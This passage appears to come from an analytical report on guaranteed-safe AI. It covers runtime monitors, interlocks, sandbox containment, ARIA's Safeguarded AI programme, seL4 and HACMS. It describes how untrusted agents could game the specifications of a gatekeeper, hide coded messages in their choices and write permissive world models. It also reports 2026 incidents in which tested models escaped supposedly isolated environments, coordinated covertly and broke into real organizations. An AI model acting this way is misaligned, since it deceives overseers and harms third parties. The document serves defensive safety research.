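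The harder problem is that every proof starts from axioms, which the checker does not verify. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would start from the standard axioms of mathematics, but a proof that a dispatch plan is safe also relies on claims about the grid, such as that station B's line can carry 300 megawatts. If that claim is wrong, even a perfect checker will accept a valid proof of safety for the plan that overloads the line.

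The selection problem therefore arises again, this time from errors in the world model instead of errors in the check. If the model wrongly treats one plan in a million as safe, a search through ten million plans will almost surely include one that is unsafe but provably safe in the model. The earlier bound on a model's error per step has the same limitation.

A sound overapproximation, the kind of model Ammann recommends, avoids this problem because it never treats an unsafe plan as safe. Under strong search, this property matters more than accuracy. If the line can carry 290 megawatts, a rating of 300 is wrong by only 10 and a rating of 250 by 40. But only the lower rating is safe to give to an optimizer, and it costs an extra £1,250 an hour. The loss would be far greater for open-ended advice, where the known sound models rule out almost everything.

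The specification can fail in the same way. GPT-4's specification allowed a program that always returns an empty list, and an agent could supply a valid proof that this program meets the specification.

Guaranteed-safe AI also relies on AI systems to help write the model and the specification, and a checker does not protect against bad axioms from an untrusted author. If an agent's reward depends on how many of its plans the gatekeeper approves, the easiest way to increase that reward may be to write a more permissive model. Developers can reduce this risk by using separate systems to write the model and propose the plans, and by having people audit the model.

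Auditing takes judgement, and current AI systems appear to be worse at judgement than at tasks a computer can score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evaluations from November 2026 and warn that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. A computer can also check the results of proof search, whereas deciding whether a specification captures harm is closer to an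 ill-defined task. AI systems may therefore become excellent at finding proofs well before anyone can rely on them to judge what is worth proving.

Even if the model is accurate, the untrusted agent still chooses among the outputs that the checker would approve. Suppose 10,000 schedules meet the specification for the next hour, and one of them would cause a kind of harm that the specification leaves out. A random choice would have a one in 10,000 chance of picking the harmful schedule, but an agent whose objective favoured that schedule would pick it every time. The guarantee covers only whether each schedule meets the specification, so an operator who does not trust the agent has to plan for the worst schedule that the checker would approve.

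The choice can also carry information. Selecting one of 10,000 schedules conveys about 13 bits, so a year of hourly choices could carry about 14 kilobytes, or more than two thousand words of ordinary text. Another AI system that knew the code could read the message in the grid's published schedules. This would matter if the safety case assumed the two systems could not coordinate.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss specifications that are deliberately stricter than safety requires, such as requiring the system to have no incentive to influence the outside world. This would rule out some harmful choices, but they acknowledge that such specifications bring their own difficulties. Most useful work also influences the outside world in some way.

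Operators can instead give the agent fewer choices. In the dispatch problem, they could require a proof that each plan is the cheapest one that meets the limits. The stations' prices differ, so only one plan qualifies, and the agent must return 500, 300 and 100 megawatts or return no plan. But a fixed solver could then do the same job. People would use a more general agent for tasks such as planning a business strategy, where nobody can state the objective completely enough to leave only one acceptable answer.

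## Bounded actuators and open action spaces

An operator who cannot narrow an agent's choices to a single plan can still limit the effect of any one choice. Hardware has long provided such limits. The oven with the weak element levelled off at 220°C whatever its controller did, and a lorry with a working speed limiter stays below its set speed even if the driver holds the pedal to the floor. These limits work equally well against careless, faulty and hostile controllers because they don't depend on who or what is in control.

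### A tank that any controller may run

In the water tank, the level follows x′ = x + u + w, where the valve can deliver at most 0.3 and the disturbance is at most 0.1. The earlier proof showed that one particular controller keeps the level between −1 and 1. Suppose the owner now wants to let an unverified AI system control the valve. The valve's limit alone does not make this safe, because a system that always adds water could take the level from 0 to 1.2 in three steps. But the two limits together keep the level from changing by more than 0.4 per step, which gives the owner time to react.

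The owner fits an interlock. While |x| ≤ 0.5, the AI system may command any valve setting. Beyond that, the old rule u = −0.2x takes over. The AI system's worst step starts at 0.5 and leads to

0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9.

The old rule then brings the level to at most 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.82, then to 0.756, and so on down towards 0.5. No controller can push the level past 1. The proof holds even if the AI system knows the threshold and has a copy of the interlock's code, provided that it cannot alter the interlock.

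With a valve range of 0.6, the first step can reach 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.2, and the protection fails. The owner can restore it by lowering the threshold to 0.3. With a valve range of 0.9, the threshold has to fall to zero, which leaves the AI system no room to act. A stronger valve lets a good controller do more, but it reduces the range in which the owner can let an unknown controller act.

The interlock can also deprive the owner of the AI system's services. If the disturbance stays at 0.1, the old rule brings the level ever closer to 0.5 without reaching it, so the AI system never regains control. A rule that opens the valve fully would bring the level from 0.9 to 0.7 in one step and to 0.5 in the next, but it would cause more wear.

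### Monitors, backups and what they require

In *runtime assurance*, a main controller does the useful work while a *runtime monitor* checks during operation whether the assumptions behind the guarantee still hold. If the monitor finds a violation, a simpler, trusted *backup controller* takes over. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup but not the main controller, which makes the method attractive for AI. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want the relevant parts of a world model to be monitorable at run time, since the model's assumptions may hold only some of the time.

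Runtime assurance requires that a single step can do only limited harm, that the monitor detects trouble in time, and that the backup can reach a safe state from wherever the main controller has left the plant.

In the tank, the valve and the disturbance determine the most that each step can add, and the monitor reads the gauge after every step. If the monitor read it only every second step, the AI system could act twice between readings, and the threshold would have to fall to 0.2. If it read only every third step, no threshold would work, because three steps can add 1.2.

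Danger is harder to detect when no sensor measures it directly. For known hazards, Dietterich recommends safety margins and sensors that detect when a system enters them. But suppose a driverless car must keep two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way. The car measures more than two metres, so it registers no problem. To recognise the near miss, the monitor would need a causal model of the scene to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

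For unknown hazards, the monitor has to recognise that a situation is new. Dietterich describes an experiment with Guyer in which a neural network learned to classify six kinds of image and then received images of four other kinds. Many of the new images were mixed in with the familiar ones in the network's internal representation, so a monitor relying on it would have missed them. Training on broader data helps, but Dietterich writes that no anomaly detection method in computer vision can guarantee to detect all novelty.

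The unstable tank, x′ = 1.5x + u + w, shows what happens when the backup is too weak. Under the worst disturbance, the valve can hold the level only up to 0.4. The AI system may therefore act only where

1.5x + 0.3 + 0.1 ≤ 0.4,

which means only when the level is exactly on target (or below it, where the same calculation applies in the other direction). The owner can make some room by letting the AI system use a third of the valve's range and reserving the full range for the backup. The AI system may then act up to a deviation of 0.13. Giving the untrusted controller a weak actuator and the backup a strong one is often a sensible design.

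Switching off is the simplest backup, and for an oven it is enough. An aircraft in flight needs a backup that can fly and land it. A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops, because it keeps producing heat, and switching off a power grid causes a blackout. An AI system can gradually become unsafe to switch off. If a hospital leaves its rotas, drug orders and bed allocation to an AI system for five years, the staff who could do this work may have left, and switching the system off could endanger patients. To keep a backup, the hospital would have to pay people to stay in practice.

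### Why reach matters more than the number of actions

A digital valve with 12-bit control has 2¹² = 4,096 settings. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, can write

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

different strings of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. This looks like the decisive difference between the two, but a large number of actions is not a problem in itself. A hundred successive commands to the valve can form about 10³⁶¹ sequences, and an analogue valve has infinitely many settings. The interlock proof covers all of them, because each setting changes the level by at most 0.3.

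An action space with only two options can be far more dangerous if one of them is to publish a hospital's patient records. The important quantity is an action's *reach*, meaning how far and how strongly its effects can spread before somebody stops them. The 10⁴⁷⁰ strings have almost no reach if they stay in a file that nobody opens, but they can have great reach if a bank's computer executes them or a patient follows them.

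The reach of language is hard to limit because other people and machines produce most of its effects. While a valve can let through no more water than its pipe allows, a message that takes almost no effort to send can prompt people to spend their savings or computers to delete their files.

### Text, code, purchases and network access

The table applies the three requirements to the outputs of a general-purpose agent.

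| Output | Limited harm per step | Timely detection | Reachable safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve setting | Yes, the valve limits it | Yes, a gauge shows the level | Yes, if the backup is strong enough |
| Text for a person | No known limit | Often not, since effects may appear months later | Sometimes, if a correction arrives before the person acts |
| Code | Only inside a closed environment | For crashes and other listed events | Yes, from a saved copy, unless the effects have spread |
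| Purchases | A spending limit caps the money but not what the goods do | Usually, from bank records | Often, through cancellation or return |
| Network access | Depends on what every reachable computer accepts | Logs show the traffic but not always its purpose | Disconnection stops further actions but does not undo earlier ones |

Purchases are the closest match to the tank. If an agent can spend up to £200 a day on office supplies and somebody reviews the account once a week, the company can lose at most £1,400 between reviews. With a thousand such agents it can lose £1.4 million, so it also needs a limit on their total spending. These limits cap only the money spent, not the harm a purchase can lead to. An agent could spend £20 on a web address that imitates a bank's, and the losses of anyone defrauded through it would not appear in the company's account.

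Code can meet all three requirements if it runs in a *sandbox*, an environment closed off from other systems. A faulty program can then delete only the files inside, and the operator can restore them from a copy. Sandboxes are therefore well suited to testing AI agents. The protection depends on the sandbox being closed, just as the interlock depends on the valve's limit being 0.3.

### Effects that nobody can reverse

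The tank's backup works because it can remove water as well as add it. Disclosure is more like a tank without a drain. Let s be the number of customer records that outsiders have seen, and let d be the number they see in the next step. Then

s′ = s + d,  d ≥ 0,

and no later action can reduce s. A monitor can at most prevent further disclosure. If a company is willing to risk 1,000 records and an agent can copy 10 a minute, staff have 100 minutes to notice and intervene. If the agent can copy 10,000 a minute, they have six seconds.

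A case from October 2026 shows why this rate matters. According to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), which cites the news site BleepingComputer, an AI security tool left a researcher's test environment and copied customer data from the American technology company WorkOS. The data included names, telephone numbers and details of business correspondence. WorkOS dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, after the bulk download had finished. The system had not adequately limited how many requests it would answer in succession.

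The researcher came forward, called the intrusion an accident and said they had deleted the data without sharing it. WorkOS and an independent firm confirmed from technical evidence that the researcher's tool was responsible. It is much harder to establish that no other copy exists.

Runtime assurance loses much of its appeal when actions are irreversible, because the monitor has to intervene before an action takes effect. The tank's interlock reacts to the level without having to predict what the AI system will do, but a monitor that approves messages before they are sent has to predict what each one will cause, so it needs a world model of the recipients.

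Designers can sometimes make an action reversible for a while. An email service can hold each message for ten minutes so that the sender can withdraw it, and a bank can delay large transfers for a day. The delay gives a monitor more time, but it slows the agent and does not help if nobody spots the problem before the delay ends.

### Test environments that were not closed

In July 2026, two AI companies reported that systems being tested had reached real organizations from environments the testers believed were isolated. The tests measured cybersecurity skill, so the companies had reduced the usual safeguards, and the tasks required breaking into computer systems.

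OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software. Its models nevertheless reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that agents meant to work separately had found ways to exchange messages and pool their discoveries. Limits on a single agent therefore did not limit what the agents could do together.

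OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion. One of its teams saw disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. No backup took over, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, after another alert.

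OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models gained access to the real systems of three organizations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that provided the environment. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, and the two organizations it reached had not noticed anything.

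One of these runs shows how little the number of actions matters. A model published software that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including one belonging to a security company that the model had not targeted.

In a third case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so the agents exceeded their authorization without any failure of isolation.

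### What the cases imply for guarantees

Many guarantees would need to assume that a system can affect its surroundings only through the channels its operators know about, and these incidents are useful evidence about that assumption. They are not failures of guaranteed-safe AI, because none of these environments had a mathematical guarantee. They are also weak evidence of how often ordinary products would do the same. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour it found.

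Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million if a sandbox is closed, and suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that it is open. Without a guarantee for an open sandbox, the operator can bound the overall risk only by

0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1 per cent.

A stronger proof about the AI system would barely change this figure. The operator would need better evidence about the sandbox.

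That evidence is harder to get for some kinds of failure than for others. Anthropic's partner had left a connection open, and a test before each run could have found it. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw, which a routine connection test would probably have missed.

An industrial process, such as heating an oven, does not search for ways around its physical limits, and no sequence of ordinary commands makes a valve with a maximum output of 0.3 deliver 0.6. A software boundary, however, may hold against one model and fail against a more capable one, so an AI system's action space can grow with its skill. Engineers therefore cannot measure such a boundary once and rely on the result for every later model.

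Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this, because their framework's guarantee covers the AI system together with the physical equipment, hardware and software around it. A proof that relied on a sandbox would therefore have to cover the sandbox too. This is the right standard, but it means developers cannot simply assume containment to make the rest of the proof easier.

### Restricting outputs by design

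Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can reply that designers do not have to give an AI system an open action space. Designers can instead connect a general-purpose system to the world through actuators that resemble the tank's valve.

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, released to a first group of testers in August 2026, is a current example. It lets AI agents operate laboratory and factory equipment through simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. Each device has a file that lists what the agent can measure and adjust, and which safety limits the system will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of limits on a robot arm's speed and angles.

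The early results suggest that an agent can be useful within such limits. Anthropic reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran dose-response experiments about three times faster than before. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its required frequency without human help 99.3 per cent of the time. In another test, Anthropic's Claude learned to align a laser by trial and error, then wrote a fixed script for the job. Engineers can inspect and test such a script much as they would an older controller, and it can run without the agent.

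These are a developer's reports of early projects, and they measure usefulness more than safety. Users supply some of the information about each device and can get it wrong. Limits on individual devices also do not cover every combination. A liquid dispenser could stay within its speed and volume limits and still mix two chemicals that react violently. Anthropic acknowledges that the work still needs expert oversight. At the biotechnology company Genentech, for example, researchers had to explain to Claude that errors from foaming samples were physical failures, not software bugs.

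For text, the equivalent of a valve is a fixed list of replies. A clinic could let an AI system choose only from 200 answers that doctors have checked and approved. An answer that is safe for one patient might still be dangerous for another. The clinic would also lose much of the benefit of a language model, because the system could not answer questions the doctors had not foreseen.

### Shortening the approved period

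Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving outputs for shorter periods, which gives errors in the world model less time to accumulate. If each ten-second step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, their formula gives a guarantee of 36.8 per cent over about 28 hours, 96.5 per cent over one hour and 99.94 per cent over one minute.

Dividing the time into shorter periods achieves nothing by itself, since 28 consecutive hours at 96.5 per cent each multiply to about 37 per cent. It helps because, between periods, the operator can take new measurements, correct the world model or refuse to renew the approval. This works well for a tank, where a new reading replaces the old prediction, but poorly for advice, because people can go on acting on the system's advice after its approval to give it has expired.

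Frequent checks also slow the agent down. Suppose an agent takes an action every ten seconds and waits 30 seconds for each check. If the operator checks every action, the agent works only a quarter of the time. Checking after every six minutes of work raises that to 92 per cent, but the agent then takes 36 actions between checks.

A series of safe periods can also lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, as can happen with a predictive controller that plans only a few steps ahead. An agent that runs a shop might stay within its trading limits every day but sell a little too much stock, until the shop can no longer fill its orders. To prevent this, the verifier has to show that each period ends in a state from which safe operation can continue. For the tank, this means a level between −1 and 1. For a business, somebody would have to define such states, and the agent would have to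 give up profitable plans that pass outside them.

### Confining deployment to an operating envelope

Operators can also choose an operating envelope in which all three requirements hold. For example, an agent that books business travel could be limited to approved airlines, £500 a trip and fully refundable tickets. The spending limit caps the company's loss, the booking record shows every purchase immediately, and staff can cancel mistaken bookings. If refundable tickets cost £60 more than ordinary ones, the company pays that extra £60 to keep a safe state within reach. But if a strike grounds the airlines, the agent cannot book a ferry and has to hand the problem to a person.

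For world models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building this kind of limit into the specification. The system would have to stay within the conditions where the physical theories are known to be accurate. Leaving those conditions would violate the specification, but something would still have to enforce the limit during operation.

Anthropic responded to its incidents in a similar way. It admits that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to keep cybersecurity tests offline by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model which targets and actions are in scope, and use a monitor that ends any run that leaves that scope. Anthropic's own monitor for these tests blocks a suspicious action before it executes, ends the task and alerts a person.

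Anthropic also advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", an assumption that was false in the July cases. The recommended wording is a requirement that still applies if someone has left a connection open, but it does not by itself prevent a model from using that connection.

Automatic enforcement can interrupt legitimate work. A monitor that wrongly stopped 1 per cent of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would halt about 1,410 runs to catch the six that mattered. If people review the alarms first, they will see mostly false ones and may start to dismiss them all. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. An unnecessary stop does little harm in a test, but it could be dangerous in a hospital without a good backup.

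Tighter boundaries also delayed work and diverted staff. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some higher-risk training for several weeks. It had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a security effort that began in April, before it knew of the incidents. OpenAI accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity" and later delayed training runs. Some of these disruptions were temporary, but an offline test remains less realistic than one with internet access, so developers may learn less from it about how a model will behave after release.

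Commercial pressure will tend to widen an envelope once a system has performed well inside it. Good behaviour in tests only weakly supports such a change. Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in its July incidents, and that monitoring becomes harder as models advance. An operator can use the spending limit to calculate the largest possible loss from letting the travel agent buy non-refundable tickets, but has no comparable figure for letting it negotiate with hotels by email.

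## Tests in power grids, supply chains and verified software

Power grids and supply chains are better places to set such limits than negotiations by email, because engineers already measure the equipment and have rules for running it. The UK's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme planned to demonstrate guaranteed-safe AI first in a domain of this kind, but it has since turned to software and has not yet run that demonstration. The best evidence about verified systems under attack still comes from older projects that had little to do with AI.

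### The gatekeeper workflow

In Dalrymple's 2024 plan for the gatekeeper, people would review every change that AI models proposed to the world model or the specification. A training process would also turn a powerful AI model into a controller that is easy to verify. The controller could enter service only if a proof checker confirmed that

for every C in I, Pr(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p.

Here I is the set of starting conditions the experts consider plausible, and p is the risk the people affected are willing to accept. The condition must hold for every member of I, even if there are infinitely many, whereas ordinary testing estimates an average over a finite list of questions.

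One of Dalrymple's example specifications requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Comparing with doing nothing is sensible for a system that adds to an existing service, but works badly for one that replaces a grid's dispatcher. Doing nothing would then cause a blackout, so hardly any harm would count against the system. The specification would need a different comparison, such as what the previous dispatcher would have done.

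In the planned demonstration, the AI system would have to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, in a domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Besides grids and supply chains, the candidates included clinical trials and mobile networks. A suitable domain had to be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agreed on how it worked and could measure it in enough detail. It also had to be predictable, so that small errors in the estimated starting state would not ruin the forecast, and it needed an existing method to compare the AI against. These are good criteria for a first test, but they favour domains that, like refineries, are easier to model than a society.

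### What the application teams produced

ARIA (2024) set aside £5.4 million for a first phase with ten application teams and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) puts the number of teams at nine. In the first phase, the teams were to find out what users needed and draft models and specifications by hand, before the programme's other strands had built any tools. It was too early to expect a certified controller, and the two teams described below have not reported one.

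The first, SAGEflex, worked on power grids from February 2025 to May 2026. As homes add batteries, electric cars and heat pumps, a central dispatcher can no longer compute and send instructions to every device. Each device could instead learn its own rule, but according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting such methods. The grid is therefore an obvious application for a gatekeeper.

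In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) trained a thousand neural networks, one for each simulated home on a standard model of a local grid. Each network controls a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. It uses only its own home's data and does not communicate with the others. During training, a simulator solves the power flow equations for the whole grid, calculates how far the homes together exceed the grid's limits, and adjusts the networks to reduce the excess. Training took 15 minutes on a single workstation graphics processor, three to five times faster than similar methods. On new test data, GradMAP's costs and limit violations were among the lowest of the methods compared.

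This result is useful, but it compares methods and sets no upper bound on violations. In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, the team had a world model (the power-flow equations) and limits on the grid that could form the basis of a specification, but it did not report a verifier. Some limits hold by construction, since a simulated battery stops charging when it is full, whatever its network outputs. Whether the shared grid stays within its limits depends on what a thousand networks do at the same moment. As with the town's electric cars, the batteries could together overload the grid even if each stayed within its own limit.

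The project's other main output, according to its own page, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, is a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by varying their power use. The page mentions no deployment.

The second team, SAILS, studied pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising applications. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. ARIA's account describes no guaranteed property, no measured comparison with existing practice and no system in service. So far, SAILS has produced the kind of groundwork required in the first phase.

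### Why the programme changed course

The largest planned grant was £18 million for a single non-profit organisation, which would develop the machine learning for the whole workflow. ARIA announced in November 2025 that it had abandoned the selection. In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills, so a dedicated team would add much less. He also said the programme would probably not have chosen any team.

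ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications in physical systems. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than a general chat service. ARIA says that rapid progress has since falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects people only from the systems that pass through it, so a safe grid controller does little to reduce the danger once anyone can use a dangerous model without a gatekeeper.

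Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new plan in version 2.0 of the thesis in May 2026. She moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof and made cybersecurity the first application. She also judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow, which was central to the original plan's highest ambition, had become less likely. In Dalrymple's simplified model, rival developers could agree not to use superhuman AI without quantitative guarantees if the agreement needed to last less than 15 years and still captured more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. Ammann does not explain in detail why she thinks agreement has become less likely.

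The stated reasons therefore concern the pace of AI and the prospects for cooperation. Neither director reports that a verified controller failed or that grids proved too hard to model. The change is not evidence that the approach fails in physical systems, but there is no evidence that it works in them either, because nobody ran the test. One of Dalrymple's reasons for preferring software does concern a difference between software and physical systems, which is that feedback is much faster in information technology. Testing a change can take minutes in software but may have to wait until winter in a power grid. Faster feedback matters if AI may soon transform society.

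Physical systems remain among the later aims. The programme is due to end in 2027, which leaves little time to build a controller, verify it and persuade an operator to use it.

### The cost of verifying a small kernel

ARIA's confidence in software rests heavily on two precedents. The first is seL4, a *microkernel*, or small operating system core that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how seL4's developers proved that about 10,000 lines of code do exactly what a formal specification requires. They also proved that seL4 enforces its access rules, that it can prevent programs in separate partitions from interfering with one another, and that the machine code preserves the meaning of the original program.

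Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven more. The team spent another nine on research and better proof tools. ARIA gives a higher total of about 27 person-years, probably because people count the supporting work differently. The table gives figures that Fisher and colleagues collected for seL4 and four other verified programs.

| Program | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years | Speed |
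|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 | 227 processor cycles per message, against 206 for an unverified kernel |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 including proof | Included | 3 | Its output runs 7 to 12 per cent slower than that of a common compiler with optimization on |
| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 | Less than twofold slowdown on most tests |
| RockSalt sandbox checker | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 | Faster than Google's checker |
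| SHA-256/HMAC cryptography | 407 | 14,400 | Not given | Equal to a standard library |

Where proof and code are counted separately, the proofs are 9 to 100 times as long as the code. Part of the variation in effort comes from the specifications. A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, has a short specification because the translated program must behave as the original does. What a correct microkernel does can't be stated as briefly. The compiler also works in more than ten independent passes, so its developers could prove each one correct separately, whereas the parts of a microkernel depend closely on one another.

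At seL4's rate, proving a million lines of code correct would take about 1,100 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the amount of code. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend verifying only the small parts that protect the rest, and writing those parts together with their proofs, because finished code is harder to verify.

### The HACMS attacks

The second precedent, HACMS, tested this advice. This programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, aimed to build vehicle software that remote attackers could not exploit. To set a baseline, a red team of professional attackers first had six weeks to study each vehicle's documents and source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. For example, they could take over a small quadcopter in flight by commanding it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer.

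The researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software in about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it could not misuse its memory, would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message it received. The red team again had six weeks and full access to the source code, but this time it failed to break in.

The second result is meaningful because the same sort of attack had succeeded against the baseline. But the researchers had also changed the processor, replaced the operating system and left out part of the navigation software, so the comparison does not show how much the proofs contributed. Six weeks without a successful attack is also weaker evidence than a proof that no attack can succeed.

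A later test examined a proved property more directly. The researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, one for the critical software and one for an ordinary Linux system running a camera application. They gave the red team full control of the Linux side. The attackers destroyed the camera application in flight but could not get out of their partition, and the flight continued normally. Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, passed similar security tests. In a separate flight test, its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

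In the last phase, the researchers added a verified monitor that overrides other software if the vehicle is about to leave a permitted area. Malware could not take the helicopter outside its zone, whether a maintenance worker installed it or it arrived on a camera. The monitor resembles the tank's interlock, but seL4 also protected the monitor from tampering.

Fisher led HACMS and is now ARIA's chief executive, so this is an insider's account of a programme that ARIA cites to support its own. Even so, the results are the strongest available evidence that verified software can resist skilled attackers who know how it works.

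### What the proofs left out

HACMS excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. The guarantee about valid messages covered only messages that arrived, so an enemy could still jam the radio. The quadcopter's security proofs covered memory and messages, but not whether it would stay in the air in a gust of wind. For that, its designers still depended on control engineering, flight tests and a model of the air.

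Verified software can still fail because of unverified code or wrong assumptions in the proof, as tests of the C compiler CompCert showed. In 2011, the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs that his team had found in C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. The few in CompCert were in a part that its developers had not yet verified and in their model of the hardware. The team found no case of incorrect output in the verified part after about six years of processor time.

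ARIA lists further gaps. The specification may be incomplete, and the list of expected attacks may omit a real one. Processor manuals contain ambiguities in their hundreds of pages of prose, and processors can leak secrets through how long their operations take. Verifying lower layers removes some of these gaps, but for many of them nobody has yet written the mathematical description that a proof would need.

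### Why exact semantics help

These gaps are narrower than those in a model of customers or patients. A programming language can have exact *semantics*, rules that define what each instruction does. The program an engineer verifies can also be an exact copy of the one that runs, and software does not wear out.

Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in a widely used cryptographic library, is a good example. A computer could send a server a short message and ask for it back. The request stated the message's length, and the server returned that many bytes without checking that the message was actually that long. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, including secret keys.

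Let n be the claimed length and m the real one. The reply is safe if n ≤ m. A corrected program compares the two first and discards the request if n is larger, so n ≤ m whenever the program reaches the instruction that copies the reply. This short proof covers every request that anyone could send.

The set of possible disturbances is also known exactly. The message format gives the length field two bytes, so n is a whole number from 0 to 65,535. By contrast, the engineer in charge of the water tank had to judge from records whether the disturbance could reach 0.1 or 0.25, and the proof failed if that judgement was wrong.

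ARIA argues on similar grounds that defenders can win in what it calls pure cyber, where an attacker can only send bits through wires. If engineers can specify everything the software is allowed to do and prove that it does nothing else, the attacker has no flaws left to find. But ARIA's definition excludes phishing, configuration mistakes, compromised suppliers and physical leaks. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even in the most favourable field, most of the damage involves people or equipment that the proof doesn't cover.

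Physical systems are harder to model, and social systems are harder still. The SAGEflex team could take the power flow equations from textbooks, though it had to treat the homes' demand as uncertain. The SAILS team had to interview people to learn how their supply chains worked. For subjects such as epidemics and the economy, Ammann does not aim for certified autonomy and suggests that researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent instead of correct. A consistent model does not contradict itself, but it can still be wrong about the world.

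### Proofs written by AI

AI could remove much of the labour behind a project like seL4, because a small program can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 formal specifications. General-purpose language models had to write a program to meet each specification and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, which is for programs written in Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. Part of the difference is probably because Dafny passes many steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more of the proof written out.

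Because the checker identifies failures, a developer with an 82 per cent success rate on a program of 100 parts would have about 82 verified parts and a list of about 18 that needed another attempt, rather than 18 hidden faults. The same rate would be alarming for a system that had to work first time. If each attempt succeeded independently, the chance that all 100 parts would succeed is about 2 in a billion.

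These figures are weak evidence of how well AI would handle a whole operating system. The tasks came with finished specifications, so they did not test whether AI can capture what users want. They were also separate from one another, whereas the parts of a kernel all depend on each other. The scores are old for this field, though ARIA still relied on them when it launched its cybersecurity call in May 2026.

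The new projects should produce better measurements. ARIA designed the call around eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. HACMS had a similar design with much longer phases. ARIA originally offered £20 million for three to six teams to build components and one to attack them. It has since announced £22 million for eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

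The announcement describes the projects' aims but gives no results. If the projects began in September as planned, the teams had completed only one cycle by early December 2026. ARIA was still accepting further proposals at that time.

The work on containing AI agents would apply directly to the sandbox problem from the previous section, where a 1 per cent chance that the sandbox was open kept the overall bound on risk at about 1 per cent. If verified isolation cut that chance to 0.01 per cent, the overall bound would fall to about 0.01 per cent.

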